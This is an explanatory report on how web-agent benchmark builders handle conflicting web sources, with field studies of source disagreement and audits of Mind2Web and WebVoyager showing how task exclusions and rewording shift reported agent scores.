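Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 94.5% of 946 parts of answers. They checked the same cited pages as the judge, so their agreement shows that the judge read the pages much as people do, but not that the pages were right.

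A ranking of sources that everyone accepts can still fail if the wrong source is identified as official. In one run, Nvidia's model Nemotron-3-Ultra kept a page from a third-party site, Outlet Mall Finder, as the "Official Directory" of a Tanger Outlets shopping centre. Liu and colleagues' automatic judges flagged this as a source-quality error. A builder's extraction program could make the same mistake, and the precedence rule would then select the wrong value.

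Builders can't settle disagreements between sources by web address alone. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) labelled the source quality of 10,343 documents from their addresses, but they warn that the label is coarse and does not rank publishers by credibility. An address may show that a page belongs to a museum, but not when the page was last updated.

### Accepting a range

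Two sources can also have the same rank. Xie and colleagues mark each answer as "consistent" if independent sources agree, "divergent" if they conflict, and "single" if there is only one. For a divergent answer, they note why the sources disagree and either accept a range or explain how they arrived at one value.

One question was how much the average selling price of cars from XPeng, a Chinese electric-vehicle maker, had changed in a year. Two authoritative sources gave different average prices because they defined the business segment differently. The builders made the gold answer a range, from −8% to −3%. The model MiniMax M2.7 found both sources but reported only the higher value, and it scored zero.

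Xie and colleagues call this error "silent source choice". Two annotators classified 500 failed answers and attributed 18% of the four strongest models' failures to this error, compared with 14% for the other five models. As a share of failures, the error was therefore no less common among the stronger models.

The scoring rule for ranges explains the zero, and it has little to do with silence. If R is the range in the gold answer and A is the agent's range, the rule measures the share of R that A covers:

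coverage = length of (A ∩ R) ÷ length of R

An agent gets full marks if it covers at least 80% of R and explains its method. It gets half marks for covering 30% to 80%, or for leaving out the method, and otherwise nothing. A single number has no length, so it always covers 0%. The rule gives these scores for the XPeng question if the agent explains its method:

| Agent's answer | Coverage of −8% to −3% | Score |
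|---|---|---|
| −5% | 0% | 0 |
| −6% to −4% | 40% | 0.5 |
| −7% to −3% | 80% | 1 |
| −50% to +50% | 100% | 1 |

An agent that answered −5% and explained both definitions would also score zero. Questions written to test source conflicts have a fairer rule, which accepts either a value inside the range or an explanation of why the sources disagree. But Xie and colleagues applied the ordinary range rule to the XPeng question.

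The last row shows the opposite fault. An answer of −50% to +50% is useless, but it gets full marks because the rule doesn't penalize wide ranges. Dividing the overlap by the total length the two ranges cover would lower that score to 5%, while −7% to −3% would still get 80%.

Ranges also made the scoring less consistent. Xie and colleagues compared their automatic grader, GPT-5.5, with two people on 200 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 overall and above 0.90 for precise values and for answers of "not available". The disagreements were mostly about ranges, where graders had trouble deciding whether borderline answers fell inside the limit.

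Accepting a range of answers may be the wrong way to settle the XPeng disagreement. If the sources define the segment differently, both figures can be right because they measure different things. A range would then also accept values in between that may have no support in either source.

The same would happen with the museum's closing time, because a range from 17:00 to 18:00 would accept 17:30, which no page lists. Ranges make more sense for estimates such as the length of a visit, because visitors take different amounts of time. For a strict limit, the builder could instead ask for a morning visit, which is possible with either closing time. The gold answer would then be valid, but the task would no longer test whether the agent can find the right closing time.

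### Naming the source in the question

A builder can also name the chosen source in the request, for example "according to the museum's official page". This satisfies Liu and colleagues' principle that agents should see every condition. It also settles the conflict without claiming that the official page is right.

Xie and colleagues give a definition with each question instead of naming a source. It specifies the period, unit and scope, so that agents don't mix calendar years with fiscal years or figures for one product with figures for a whole segment. Agents still have to find the documents themselves, so the benchmark still tests search. The XPeng question shows how hard it is to anticipate every difference, since the two sources still disagreed about what the segment included.

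A task's wording helps only if the scoring enforces it. In the Berlin task from *WorldTravel*, the family asks to finish each visit within the opening hours of the attraction or restaurant. That request overrides the rule that lets visits run past closing, but the scoring programs don't check whether the agent followed it.

An LLM judge can also apply a condition unevenly. Liu and colleagues have a language model derive a new list of hard constraints from the question for every run. Across 16 runs of each task, the number of constraints stayed the same for only one task out of 100. Some of the variation may come from the model splitting one condition into two, so the figure doesn't show how often a condition disappeared. But a builder who adds "official page" to a question should check that the requirement appears in every list.

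Naming a source in the question also changes the agent's task from finding the correct answer to finding that source's answer. Suppose the museum announces a 17:00 closing time on social media but forgets to update its website. If the question asks for the closing time on the website, an agent that answers 17:00 is marked wrong, even though the museum does close then. The gold answer is easier to defend, but the benchmark now rewards an outdated answer that could lead a visitor to arrive after closing.

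### Dropping or repairing the item

Deleting disputed items is the simplest rule and the hardest for outsiders to check. *WorldTravel* kept only tasks that passed all its reviews. Mishra and colleagues had seven reviewers screen candidate questions for their benchmark, and the reviewers agreed on 98.21% of decisions about which to keep. Some rejected questions went into the training data instead.

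Before adding a task to the benchmark, Xie and colleagues check that every cited page is reachable or archived, every record is complete, and the calculations are consistent. If a task fails, they revise it where they can and repeat the checks.

The builders also keep some questions that have no reliable answer. Qualcomm doesn't publish the profit margin of its Cloud AI 100 chip, and no established research firm estimates it, so the gold answer is "not available". An agent that explains this gets full marks, and one that gives a precise figure gets zero. The builders limit the number of such questions in each task, since an agent could otherwise do well by declining to answer.

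Neither *WorldTravel* nor Xie and colleagues report how many items they dropped or repaired because sources disagreed. This number matters because dropping items changes the mix of tasks. If each fact independently had a 5% chance of a source conflict, a builder who deleted every task with a conflict would lose about 26% of tasks with six facts and 43% of those with eleven. The remaining benchmark would favor shorter tasks and better-documented places, and would probably be easier for agents than real requests. Field studies of how often web sources disagree can supply a more realistic rate.

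### Keeping the conflict in the test

A builder may instead want to test how an agent handles conflicting pages. Mishra and colleagues do this with 736 questions, each paired with about five retrieved documents. A model must answer with citations, or refuse if the documents don't contain enough evidence.

The questions fall into the five types that Cattan and colleagues proposed. The sources agree in 211 questions and give complementary information in 221. Some information is outdated in 158 questions, the sources report conflicting opinions or research results in 109, and 37 involve misinformation. The type determines the expected response, which might be a balanced summary of a dispute between researchers or a correction of an outdated ticket price.

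These numbers don't measure how common each type is on the web. Mishra and colleagues had to put together 100 of the questions separately because ordinary web searches didn't reliably turn up some types, such as a fact that had since changed. A builder who wants to test agents on old prices or hours may also have to seek out or create suitable conflicts.

With this approach, builders don't have to choose a value, but they do have to judge responses, which is also difficult. Mishra and colleagues used three language models as judges and compared them with people. The judges agreed only moderately with people on whether a response suited the type of conflict (kappa 0.41). They agreed more on whether the documents supported the claims (0.78) and whether the response adopted the correct answer (0.79). People didn't fully agree with each other about suitable responses either (0.67). The score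 that most directly measures how a model handles conflicts is therefore the least reliable of the three.

The builder also has to classify the conflict correctly, because the wrong type leads to the wrong expected response. Reviewers agreed on the type for 94.77% of the candidate questions they screened for the benchmark, but only 83.46% of the training examples.

Some Rome tasks in *WorldTravel* contain deliberate inconsistencies between pages. One page may link a performance to an institution while another lists it at a different venue. Both can be right, for example if an opera company performs outdoors in summer. The agent still has to find the actual venue, because the wrong one gives the wrong travel time and could disrupt the rest of the evening's schedule.

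Cattan and colleagues would probably call this complementary information. *WorldTravel* publishes sample tasks for Berlin and Vienna but none for Rome, so there is no worked example of how the builders expect an agent to determine the venue. The builders wrote the replica pages, so they can decide which venue is correct. On a live site, a builder would need outside evidence, such as confirmation from the box office.

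A conflict on live pages can also disappear. If the blogger corrects the museum's closing time, a task about conflicting hours becomes an ordinary lookup, but the scoring may still require the agent to mention a disagreement. Mishra and colleagues avoid this by using a snapshot of the retrieved documents. Their labels describe only the evidence in those documents, so a model can get full marks for a conclusion that has since become false.

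### What to record for each value

Whichever rule a builder uses, another person should be able to repeat the decision. That requires the source of each value, the date on which the builder saw it, the rule applied and the values rejected. For the museum, the record could look like this:

| Quantity | Value kept | Source and date seen | Rule applied | Rejected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday closing time | 18:00 | Official page, 3 March | Official page outranks blogs | 17:00, three-year-old blog post |
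| Adult ticket | €14 | Official page, 3 March | Official page outranks blogs | €11, three-year-old blog post |
| Time in the galleries | 2 hours | Official page, 3 March | Separate quantity | None |
| Time in the queue | 30 minutes | Visitor reviews, 4 March | Separate quantity | None |

The date helps a later auditor tell a misreading from a change in the source. If the official page lists 17:30 in October, the builder may have copied the time wrongly in March, or the museum may have changed its hours since. A saved copy of the page from 3 March would settle the question. The rejected values and the rule are useful if the builder later learns that the official page was already wrong in March, because the builder can then search the records for every gold answer that depended on that page.

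Xie and colleagues come closest to such a record. For each answer, they store the web addresses, the level of each source, whether the page supports the value, whether the sources agree, the cause of any disagreement, and the steps of any calculation. Their list of fields doesn't include the date someone viewed each page. Mishra and colleagues store a timestamp with each document where one is available.

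An error in an example published by Xie and colleagues shows why the record should include the calculation. For a question about the gross profit per vehicle of the Chinese carmaker BYD, the gold answer is 38,200 yuan, with an accepted range of 35,000 to 42,000. The stated inputs are segment revenue of 602 billion yuan, a gross margin of 20.2% and 4.27 million vehicles. These give about 28,500 yuan (602 billion × 0.202 ÷ 4.27 million), well below the accepted range.

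GPT-5.5 lost half a mark on this question for using the company's total revenue, 777 billion yuan, instead of the segment's. But using total revenue with the other published inputs gives about 36,800 yuan, which is inside the range, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. The builders' audit was supposed to catch inconsistent calculations, but either it missed this one or the mistake was introduced later. Readers can find the inconsistency themselves because the paper includes the inputs.

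## Field studies of how often web sources disagree

A benchmark builder who deletes every task with conflicting sources needs to know how common conflicts are. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, measured how often web sources disagree about share prices and flight times. They expected clean data because wrong values can have unpleasant consequences. The study, first published in 2012 with data from 2011, remains the classic measurement.

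### Share prices and flight times

Li and colleagues found stock sites by searching for phrases such as "stock price quotes" and going through the top 200 results. They excluded sites that needed JavaScript or blocked their program's requests, which left 55. On every weekday in July 2011, an hour after the market closed, the program collected 16 facts about each of 1,000 stocks, such as the last price and the trading volume.

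For flights, the researchers used three airlines' sites, eight airports' sites and 27 third-party sites such as Orbitz. They collected scheduled and actual times and gate numbers for 1,200 flights a day in December 2011. They treated times up to ten minutes apart as equal, and allowed other numbers to differ by up to 1% of the median for that kind of fact. Their detailed results come from one day for each subject.

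| | Stocks | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| Sites compared | 55 | 38 |
| Facts with more than one value | 83% | 39% |
| Average number of different values per fact | 3.7 | 1.45 |
| Average accuracy of a site | 86% | 80% |
| Facts whose most common value was right | 90.8% | 86.4% |

Much of the disagreement about stocks came from one site, StockSmart, which had stopped updating its data on June 1 but still returned pages. Excluding it lowers the share of facts with more than one value from 83% to 63%.

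The rate of conflicts also depends on how many sites a builder compares. An average stock fact appeared on about 36 sites and an average flight fact on about 12, so a builder who reads two pages will notice fewer conflicts. About 61% of flight facts had no conflict. If conflicts were independent, a builder who compared as many flight sites as Li and colleagues and deleted every task with a conflict would lose about 95% of tasks with six facts (1 − 0.61⁶).

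Sites disagree about some facts much more than others. They gave an average of 1.14 different values for a stock's previous closing price and 7.42 for its trading volume. For flights, they gave 1.1 values for the scheduled departure and 1.98 for the actual one. A museum's closing time, like a scheduled departure, is set in advance, so it may cause fewer conflicts than a price or a free slot.

To find out why sites disagreed, the researchers checked 25 facts by hand for each subject. For stocks, they attributed 46% of the inconsistency to different definitions, such as when one site gave a quarterly dividend and another gave an annual one. Stale data caused 34%. In another 6%, sites had matched a stock symbol to the wrong company, often after the original company's symbol had been retired. Most of the rest were unexplained errors, and one site had written 76 billion instead of 76 million.

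For flights, 56% of the inconsistency came from plain errors, 33% from different definitions and 11% from stale data. For example, some sites counted a flight as departed when it left the gate, and others when it took off. The percentages are rough because five of the 25 facts checked for each subject were chosen because they had the most different values.

A single site can also list one fact correctly and another incorrectly. For American Airlines flight 119, the airline listed a departure at 6:15 pm and an arrival at 9:40 pm. FlightAware had the right departure time but an impossible arrival time, and Orbitz had both wrong. Benchmark builders will miss this if they rank each site as a whole instead of ranking sites separately for each kind of fact.

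### Why the most common value can be wrong

Flight sites disagreed less than stock sites, yet their most common value was wrong more often. Li and colleagues attribute this to copying among the flight sites. One group of five sites that shared data was 71% accurate, and another group of four was 53% accurate. Sites in a group repeated the same mistakes, so each mistake was counted several times. When the researchers kept one site from each group, the accuracy of the most common flight value rose from 86.4% to 92.7%.

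For stocks, the same step raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 92.3%. In the largest group, 11 sites used data from one company, Financial Content, but that data was 92% accurate, so copying it did less harm than copying poor data would have.

When more than half of the sites agreed on a fact, they were right 98% of the time for stocks and 88% of the time for flights. When only 50% to 60% of the sites supported the leading flight value, it was right half the time. In the museum example, the three travel sites that list 17:00 might be one old blog post and two copies of it. Statistical methods can give copied values less weight, but a builder first has to suspect the copying.

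All these accuracy figures depend on a reference that also came from websites. For stocks, Li and colleagues took a vote among five popular financial sites. For flights, they treated the three airlines' own sites as correct, so they could not measure how often official pages are wrong. They acknowledge that it is hard to build a reference without observing the real event. Bloomberg matched the reference for only 83% of stock facts, possibly because it defined some statistics differently rather than because it was careless.

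### Official listings against phone calls

Testing an official page requires contacting the place it describes. The largest such checks concern American health insurers, which publish directories of the doctors they cover. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people, had callers phone the listed offices. For each insurer, CMS sampled 108 providers, split evenly between four types, and checked every location listed for each provider (CMS, 2016).

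CMS's *Online Provider Directory Review Report Round Two* (2018) found at least one inaccuracy at 52.20% of 14,869 listed locations. The next round, in CMS's *Online Provider Directory Review Report* (2018), found inaccuracies at 48.74% of 10,504 locations. The small drop may not be an improvement, because CMS reviewed largely different insurers each time.

These figures measure how many listings contain at least one error. If a listing had four facts and each was wrong 15% of the time, independently of the others, about 48% of listings would contain an error. A benchmark builder who needs only the address might therefore face a much lower error rate than these figures suggest. The callers also checked only what the directories contained, so they could not find doctors whom the insurers had left out.

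Inspectors at the US health department covered that gap for maternity care. For HHS OIG's *Inaccurate Medicaid Managed Care Provider Directories May Limit Enrollees’ Access*, they took providers from lists that three large insurers had sent to five states, then looked them up in the insurers' public directories. TechTarget's *OIG*, a news article about the findings, gives the results by insurer:

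| Insurer | Listed providers not in the network | Network providers missing from the directory | Correctly listed providers with wrong contact details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centene | 22% | 35% | 37% |
| Elevance | 4% | 11% | 41% |
| UnitedHealthcare | 6% | 25% | 22% |

Elevance did best on who belonged in the directory and worst on how to reach them, so its directory would deserve a high rank for the first kind of fact and a low rank for the second.

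According to HHS OIG's *Inaccurate Medicaid Managed Care Network Lists May Compromise State Oversight*, about a quarter of the maternity providers on the lists that insurers gave to states told inspectors they were not in the network, compared with 9% across the public directories. A rule that prefers "the official source" cannot resolve a conflict between a list and a directory when both come from the same insurer.

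Outdated entries are part of the problem. HHS OIG's *Many Medicare Advantage and Medicaid Managed Care Plans Have Limited Behavioral Health* found that most inactive mental-health providers should not have appeared as network members. Some no longer worked at any listed location.

An insurer's directory is an official source for which doctors the insurer covers, but its addresses are second-hand. Butala, Jiwani and Bucholz (2024), in *Characterizing physician directory data quality*, point out that practices send their details to each insurer separately, in different formats and on different schedules. A museum that writes its own web page avoids this step, though its staff can still forget to update the page. The directory error rates therefore show that official listings can be wrong, but they are not an estimate of how often museums' websites are wrong.

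Butala and colleagues also show how strict definitions can make disagreement look worse. They compared the listings of 449,282 physicians who appeared in at least two of five insurers' directories. Depending on the insurer, 16.5% to 27.9% of physicians had consistent addresses, but a physician counted as consistent only if every directory gave the same full set of addresses. A doctor who worked at three clinics would count as inconsistent if one directory omitted the third, even if every published address was right.

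Requiring agreement among several sources lowers the figure further. If each of five directories had a 75% chance of listing a doctor's addresses correctly and completely, all five would do so for only about 24% of doctors (0.75⁵). The rate of agreement can therefore be low even when each directory is mostly right.

The differences between specialties suggest that people maintain the facts their customers use. Addresses agreed for 41.5% of family doctors but 11.7% of radiologists, whom patients seldom look up. Butala and colleagues see incentives as a possible cause. If the same holds for tourism, a museum's closing time may be more reliable than its library's hours, but none of these studies tested this.

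### A pharmacy that was "Open 24 hours"

*Prescription denied* (Khan and Howard, 2026), a smaller audit, shows what happens when a benchmark builder checks an official listing against a popular map. It used California's official pharmacy directory for people with public health insurance. In September 2025, a researcher phoned all 95 pharmacies listed within ten miles of Fresno and asked whether they accepted new patients with this insurance.

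Only 29 pharmacies confirmed without restrictions. Of the other 66, 46 refused only certain controlled drugs, such as pain medication, so their listings were not necessarily wrong. The clearest errors were 11 listings that Khan and Howard call "phantom". Five of these pharmacies had closed, four did not serve the public, and two had no working phone contact.

The researchers then looked up the pharmacies on Google Maps and found that it was wrong about five of the 11. It showed PharMerica, which serves only long-term care facilities, as "Open 24 hours". A program could extract that value correctly, and the state directory would appear to confirm that the pharmacy was open to the public. A benchmark that used it as the gold answer would then reward agents for sending a patient to a pharmacy that doesn't serve the public.

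Google listed a working phone number for Herndon Pharmacy, while callers who used the directory's number were cut off immediately. Neither always preferring the official directory nor always preferring Google would have given the right answer in both cases.

Google was checked only for pharmacies that the directory already had wrong, so five errors out of 11 can't be read as its general error rate. The check also took place in January 2026, four months after the calls, so some details may have changed. For benchmark builders, the results show that two public sources can both be wrong about the same place. The phone calls revealed errors that comparing the two sources would not reliably have caught.

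### Matching records to the same place

Before comparing two closing times, a benchmark builder has to establish that they belong to the same place. Stocks and flights can be matched by their symbols and numbers, but a restaurant may appear under different names, with its address written in different ways. Low, Tekler and Cheah (2021) addressed this problem in *An End-to-End Point of Interest (POI) Conflation Framework*, using 12,106 records from Tampines, a town in eastern Singapore. The records came from Google Places, the commercial map service HERE, the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap and two government databases.

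Their program compared records in four steps:

1. It took all records within 100 metres of each other as possible matches, because sources can place the same business that far apart.
2. It compared the names after sorting their words alphabetically, so that word order did not matter.
3. It compared the addresses, giving more weight to rare details such as a block number than to a street name that all the neighbours share.
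4. A classifier trained on pairs that people had labelled by hand used the two similarity scores to decide whether the records matched.

The program merged the 12,106 records into 8,699 places. Low and colleagues report a matching accuracy of 97.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on matching pairs and on non-matching pairs. Real matches are rare, with 200 matching pairs and 8,498 non-matching ones in the hand-labelled data, so even a low error rate on non-matching pairs could make a large share of the program's matches wrong.

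A quarter of those pairs, about 50 matches and 2,124 non-matches, served as the test set. The program's accuracy on all pairs was 97.2%. The two accuracy figures imply that it found about 49 of the 50 true matches and declared about 60 false ones, so more than half of the pairs it called matches would have been different places.

A false match creates a false conflict between sources. If the program merges a museum with the café next door, the builder sees closing times of 18:00 and 22:00 for one place. A missed match can hide a real conflict, because each record looks like a separate place with undisputed hours. Both errors affect any conflict rate calculated from automatically matched records, so a builder should check a sample of matches before checking the facts.

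Duplicates within a single source also cause problems. *Facilitating accurate health provider directories using natural language processing* describes an earlier audit of 4,754 dermatologist listings, in which 45.5% were duplicates in the same insurer's directory. A benchmark builder who treated these as independent confirmations would be counting one source several times. Among the remaining listings, callers could reach and get an appointment with only 48.9% of the dermatologists.

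When matched records in Tampines had different names or addresses, Low and colleagues kept the longest name or address from the highest-ranked source. They ranked government databases first, then Google Places, HERE and OpenStreetMap. Their merged records did not include opening hours, so the study shows how to match places but not how often sources disagree about closing times. The merging removed 3,407 records, so at least 61% of the places had only one record and nothing to compare it with.

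### Bars, restaurants and food pantries

Studies of ordinary businesses cover places more like those in travel benchmarks, but most compare one map with another. *Using Persistent Homology to Analyze Access to Heterogeneous-Quality Resources and Heterogeneous-Severity Nuisances* (2026), which studied access to bars in Chicago, started with 949 bars and pubs from OpenStreetMap and kept 734 after checking names and coordinates against Google Maps. The paper suggests that outdated OpenStreetMap data is the likely reason for the 23% loss. However, nobody visited the missing bars, and some may have been open but hard to find on Google.

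A wider comparison found less disagreement. *A Generalized Framework for Measuring Pedestrian Accessibility around the World* (2021) sampled 50 OpenStreetMap destinations in each of its cities and looked for them on Google's map, satellite images and street photographs. On average, 87.6% appeared on at least two of the three, or passed a more limited check where no street photograph existed. Of the destinations missing from Google's map, 45% were visible in its street photographs. A place's absence from one map is therefore weak evidence that it has closed.

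Chain stores seem easier to track. *Overture POI data for the United Kingdom* (2023) compared Overture, an open database of places, with a trusted list of British supermarkets. The two sources' shop counts differed by less than 5% for three chains. A benchmark built around large chains may therefore have fewer faulty places than one built around independent bars, though a correct shop count doesn't show whether the listed closing times are right.

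In *Assessing changes in the food retail environment during the COVID-19 pandemic*, New York researchers tried to establish the status of 1,832 restaurants using online searches, then phone calls and visits. Online data settled 78% of cases, the other 22% required a phone call, and 9% of all the restaurants also required a visit. The pandemic had closed many businesses, so the shares requiring a call or visit were probably higher than in a normal year.

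The share of restaurants that needed a call varied by neighbourhood, from 11% in well-off areas to 29% in Chinese neighbourhoods and 31% in poorer areas. A benchmark limited to places whose status is clear online will therefore lean towards well-off areas. Its answers may be more accurate, but an agent's score will be a weaker measure of how well it serves people elsewhere.

Sometimes no source gives the fact. *A descriptive analysis of food pantries in twelve American states* found no days of operation for 34.4% of the pantries it studied. A benchmark builder who fills such gaps with default hours, or includes only places with published hours, hides a problem that an agent would meet in real use.

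None of these figures shows how often the sites that benchmarks use give wrong closing times or ticket prices. The flight study comes closest, since WebVoyager includes Google Flights, but it covered times and gates rather than fares. Its sample also left out JavaScript sites, which are now common in web-agent tests. The causes of disagreement apply to current sites better than the percentages do. A benchmark builder can expect different definitions, copied errors and neglected pages on a travel site, even if their shares differ from those of 2011.

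### When the answer depends on who asks

Two people can also read the same source and get different answers. If a museum has reduced prices for seniors or EU citizens and a request leaves out the travellers' ages or citizenship, "the adult price" may have more than one correct value. The page shows all the prices, so adding those details to the request removes the ambiguity.

It is harder to notice when a site returns different content to different visitors. Li and colleagues tried to collect data from 76 stock sites, and four rejected their program, although a person with a browser could presumably have read those sites. Bot detection also blocks web agents in live benchmarks. A builder who checks a gold answer in an ordinary browser may therefore confirm it on a page that the agent never sees.

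The Fresno audit found a similar difference by phone. The researcher could not get through to any of the 22 CVS pharmacies on the patient line, but 19 confirmed on a line for health-care providers that they accepted the insurance. This is hard to reconcile with Khan and Howard's categories, which count only nine listings with barriers such as long holds and blocked calls. Still, someone using the provider line would have recorded a different answer than a patient calling the same pharmacies.

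These cases show that access depends on the visitor, but not how often a shop or hotel shows two visitors different prices. Li and colleagues did not vary the visitor, so their figures don't distinguish such differences from ordinary source conflicts. To measure price differences between visitors, a benchmark builder could load the same booking pages at the same time from two countries, with the same dates, currency and number of guests. A second pair of browsers with identical settings would show how much prices vary for other reasons, such as a sale between page loads.

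Suppose prices differed between the two countries on 11% of pages, and between the identical browsers on 3%. Location would then account for roughly eight percentage points. The builder could repeat the comparison with and without an account, or with a new and an old browsing session. Until someone has run these comparisons for a site, the record for each price should include the visitor's country, currency, account status and session as well as the date. Otherwise, a later auditor who sees €16 instead of €14 cannot tell whether the museum raised its price or the website shows a different price to visitors from another country.

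## Audits and repair records of published benchmarks

An auditor rechecks a released benchmark by reading its tasks or trying them again, and counts the ones that no longer work. These counts are the most direct evidence of what happens to tasks after release, but they depend heavily on what the auditor considers a fault.

### Why two audits of Mind2Web found 12% and 47%

Two teams have rechecked large parts of Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark of saved pages and recorded demonstrations. In *WebCanvas* (2024), Pan, Kong and colleagues tried 780 of its tasks on the live websites about a year after the benchmark's release. They found that 96 (12%) had expired because the sites had changed their content or the way they worked. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks for Online-Mind2Web, released in 2025, and judged that 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference path, meaning the recorded steps no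 longer led to the result.

Pan and colleagues' 96 tasks and Xue and colleagues' 47% were counted differently, so they don't show that the share of expired tasks quadrupled in a year. If a shop moves its "Returns" link from the top of the page to the bottom, the recorded click no longer works, but a customer can still return a purchase. That task could be part of the 47% but would not be among the 96. Because the 47% combines tasks like this with impossible ones, it doesn't show how many tasks had become impossible.

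The samples also differed. Before choosing their 780 tasks, Pan and colleagues excluded any that mentioned a specific date or time. A request for a hotel on a particular night is certain to expire, so their 12% figure leaves out the tasks most likely to fail. Xue and colleagues drew their 650 tasks at random from the whole dataset, by which time the websites had had about another year to change.

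A later check by Pan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much outdated paths matter. They released 542 of the tasks as a live benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, and found faults in 18 of them over three months. Seven had expired, and 11 could still be completed but by a different route. If the same ratio had held during Mind2Web's first year, there would have been about 151 outdated paths in addition to the 96 expired tasks. Together they would have made up about 32% of the 780 tasks, much closer to 47%, although a ratio based on 18 tasks is very uncertain.

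Pan and colleagues also discarded 142 tasks because the request was ambiguous or they couldn't clearly define the steps to score. They reworded another 51. A builder who moves an old benchmark to live websites may therefore lose more tasks to unclear wording than to expiry. Xue and colleagues' final set has 300 tasks: 167 kept from Mind2Web, 24 rewritten from it, 34 taken from Mind2Web-Live and 75 new ones.

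### The audit of WebVoyager

Akkil and colleagues had two annotators independently review all 643 tasks in WebVoyager and compared how other teams had used the benchmark. Their audit, published in March 2026, lists 11 shortcomings. Five are about the tasks, and six are about how teams run and score them.

| Shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| The request doesn't require a particular website | An agent that fails on a recipe site can search elsewhere |
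| Ambiguous requests | "Book a hotel" when the builders meant "find a hotel" |
| Fixed dates | More than 75 tasks |
| Dependence on the time of day | Locksmiths "open now" |
| Easy tasks | About 15% of tasks, such as finding the 100-metre world record |
| Different test locations | ESPN may hide ice hockey from its homepage in some countries |
| Different treatment of CAPTCHAs and outages | Some teams count them as failures, others don't say |
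| Different scoring methods | People, a language model or both |
| Subjective success | Annotators may disagree about what "high-rated" means |
| Private changes to the task list | Each team drops or edits different tasks |
| Limited reporting | Most teams publish only success rates |

Teams had been replacing the expired dates by hand. One team added eight months to each date, and many didn't explain what they did. The choice of dates affects difficulty because some calendars make an agent click through one month at a time. Akkil and colleagues' program sets dates relative to the day of the test, such as 20 to 24 days ahead for the Bali hotel, so every team faces a similar calendar.

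The offset also changes other parts of the task. The stay in Bali is now four nights instead of three. The season and day of the week vary with the test date, so an agent tested on December 1 would have to look for a room from December 21 to 25, when prices and availability may be unusual.

Another task was to find a hotel in Paris for "the weekend of March 3-5, 2024", but those dates ran from Sunday to Tuesday. They fell on a weekend in 2023, so the writer may have changed the year without checking a calendar. The revised request is still for a "weekend", so the program has to find a suitable Friday as well as count days.

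Akkil and colleagues' change from "open now" to "open at 10.00AM" removes the dependence on the hour of the test but not on the day. A locksmith who opens at ten on Tuesdays may be closed on Sundays, so the request would need a weekday too.

The revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks, with 35 for each of 14 websites and 45 for search engines. Each task names the required website and has written criteria for success. The annotators agreed on 95.9% of their judgments. If those judgments were pass-or-fail verdicts on the tested agent, which passed 68.6% of tasks, two annotators who randomly marked 68.6% of tasks as passes would agree about 57% of the time. The high agreement suggests that the instructions are clear, but annotators can still agree on an outdated answer.

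The auditors had a commercial interest in the subject. They work for Emergence AI, and three of them helped write the paper on the company's web agent, Agent-E. They have published the tasks and the annotation tool, so other researchers can repeat the test.

### Why Operator scored 68.6% instead of 87%

OpenAI reported that its web agent, Operator, succeeded on 87% of WebVoyager tasks, but Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on their revised version of the benchmark. Stale tasks alone can't explain this drop, because repairing them should usually raise a score. For example, an agent can't book a room for a past date, but it may succeed once the task is updated to a future one. OpenAI had also removed an unknown number of tasks before its test, possibly including the expired ones.

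Akkil and colleagues made other changes that could lower the score. They replaced easy tasks with harder ones and counted a task as failed if the agent completed it on the wrong website. People graded every run, but how OpenAI graded its own runs is not publicly known. Operator's success rate also varied from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com, so the number of tasks from each site affects the average.

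A rough calculation suggests that the easy tasks can't explain the whole drop in Operator's score. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were easy and Operator solved all of them, replacing every one with a task it failed would have lowered its score from 87% to 72%, provided nothing else changed. The remaining drop of more than three points would need other causes, such as Akkil and colleagues' website rule, the grading or changes to the sites.

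Akkil and colleagues tested Operator only on the new benchmark. Their result shows that the 87% score doesn't carry over to clearer and harder tasks, but not how much of the difference came from any one fault. A fair test of the cause would run the same version of Operator on the old and new wording of each task, on the same day and with the same graders.

### Private lists of excluded tasks

WebVoyager's creators haven't actively maintained it, so teams that test agents on it decide for themselves which tasks are still fair. The next table uses the task counts and scores that Akkil and colleagues collected. Its last column gives each agent's lowest possible score on all 643 tasks, counting every task its team dropped as a failure.

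| Agent | Tasks dropped | Reported score | Lowest possible score on 643 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 55 | 89% | 81.4% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 8 | 85.8% | 84.7% |
| Convergence | 3 | 82% | 81.6% |
| Agent-E with automatic checking | 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

Browser Use's lead of nearly eight points over Agent-E could shrink to 0.2 points if the 55 tasks were counted against it. Some of those tasks were probably impossible for any agent, and counting them would be unfair, but Akkil and colleagues judged that many were only difficult. The Browser Use team also reviewed by hand only the runs that its automatic grader had marked as failed or unknown. This review could correct wrongly failed runs but not wrongly passed ones, so it could only raise the score.

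Skyvern's low number of exclusions is misleading because its team made other tasks easier. For example, the team changed a request for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating to one with "at least a 4.5-star rating", which is easier to find because more recipes qualify. Readers need the full wording of every task to spot such edits.

Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, published their exclusions and measured the effect. In October 2026 they cut WebVoyager in three steps:

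| Reason for removal | Tasks removed | Tasks left |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier teams had treated the tasks as impossible | 48 | 595 |
| Cambridge Dictionary blocked their browser | 43 | 552 |
| They had run the old wording of tasks that another team had since updated | 16 | 536 |

One of their agents scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the remaining 536, a rise of 8.9 points that came entirely from removing tasks. Training part of another version of their agent on new data raised its score by 5.6 points on a fixed set of 536 tasks. The choice of tasks can therefore change a score more than a real improvement in the agent does.

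The size of the effect depends on how many tasks a team removes and how often the agent passes them:

full score = (1 − d) × score on kept tasks + d × score on removed tasks

Here d is the share of tasks removed. For WebVoyager, d was 16.6%, and the LLM judge had passed 17 of the 107 removed tasks (15.9%). Pham-Dinh and colleagues also removed 20 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, because nine websites often blocked their browser. The same agent's score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%, because the removed share was smaller and the agent had passed about four of the 20 tasks, close to its usual rate.

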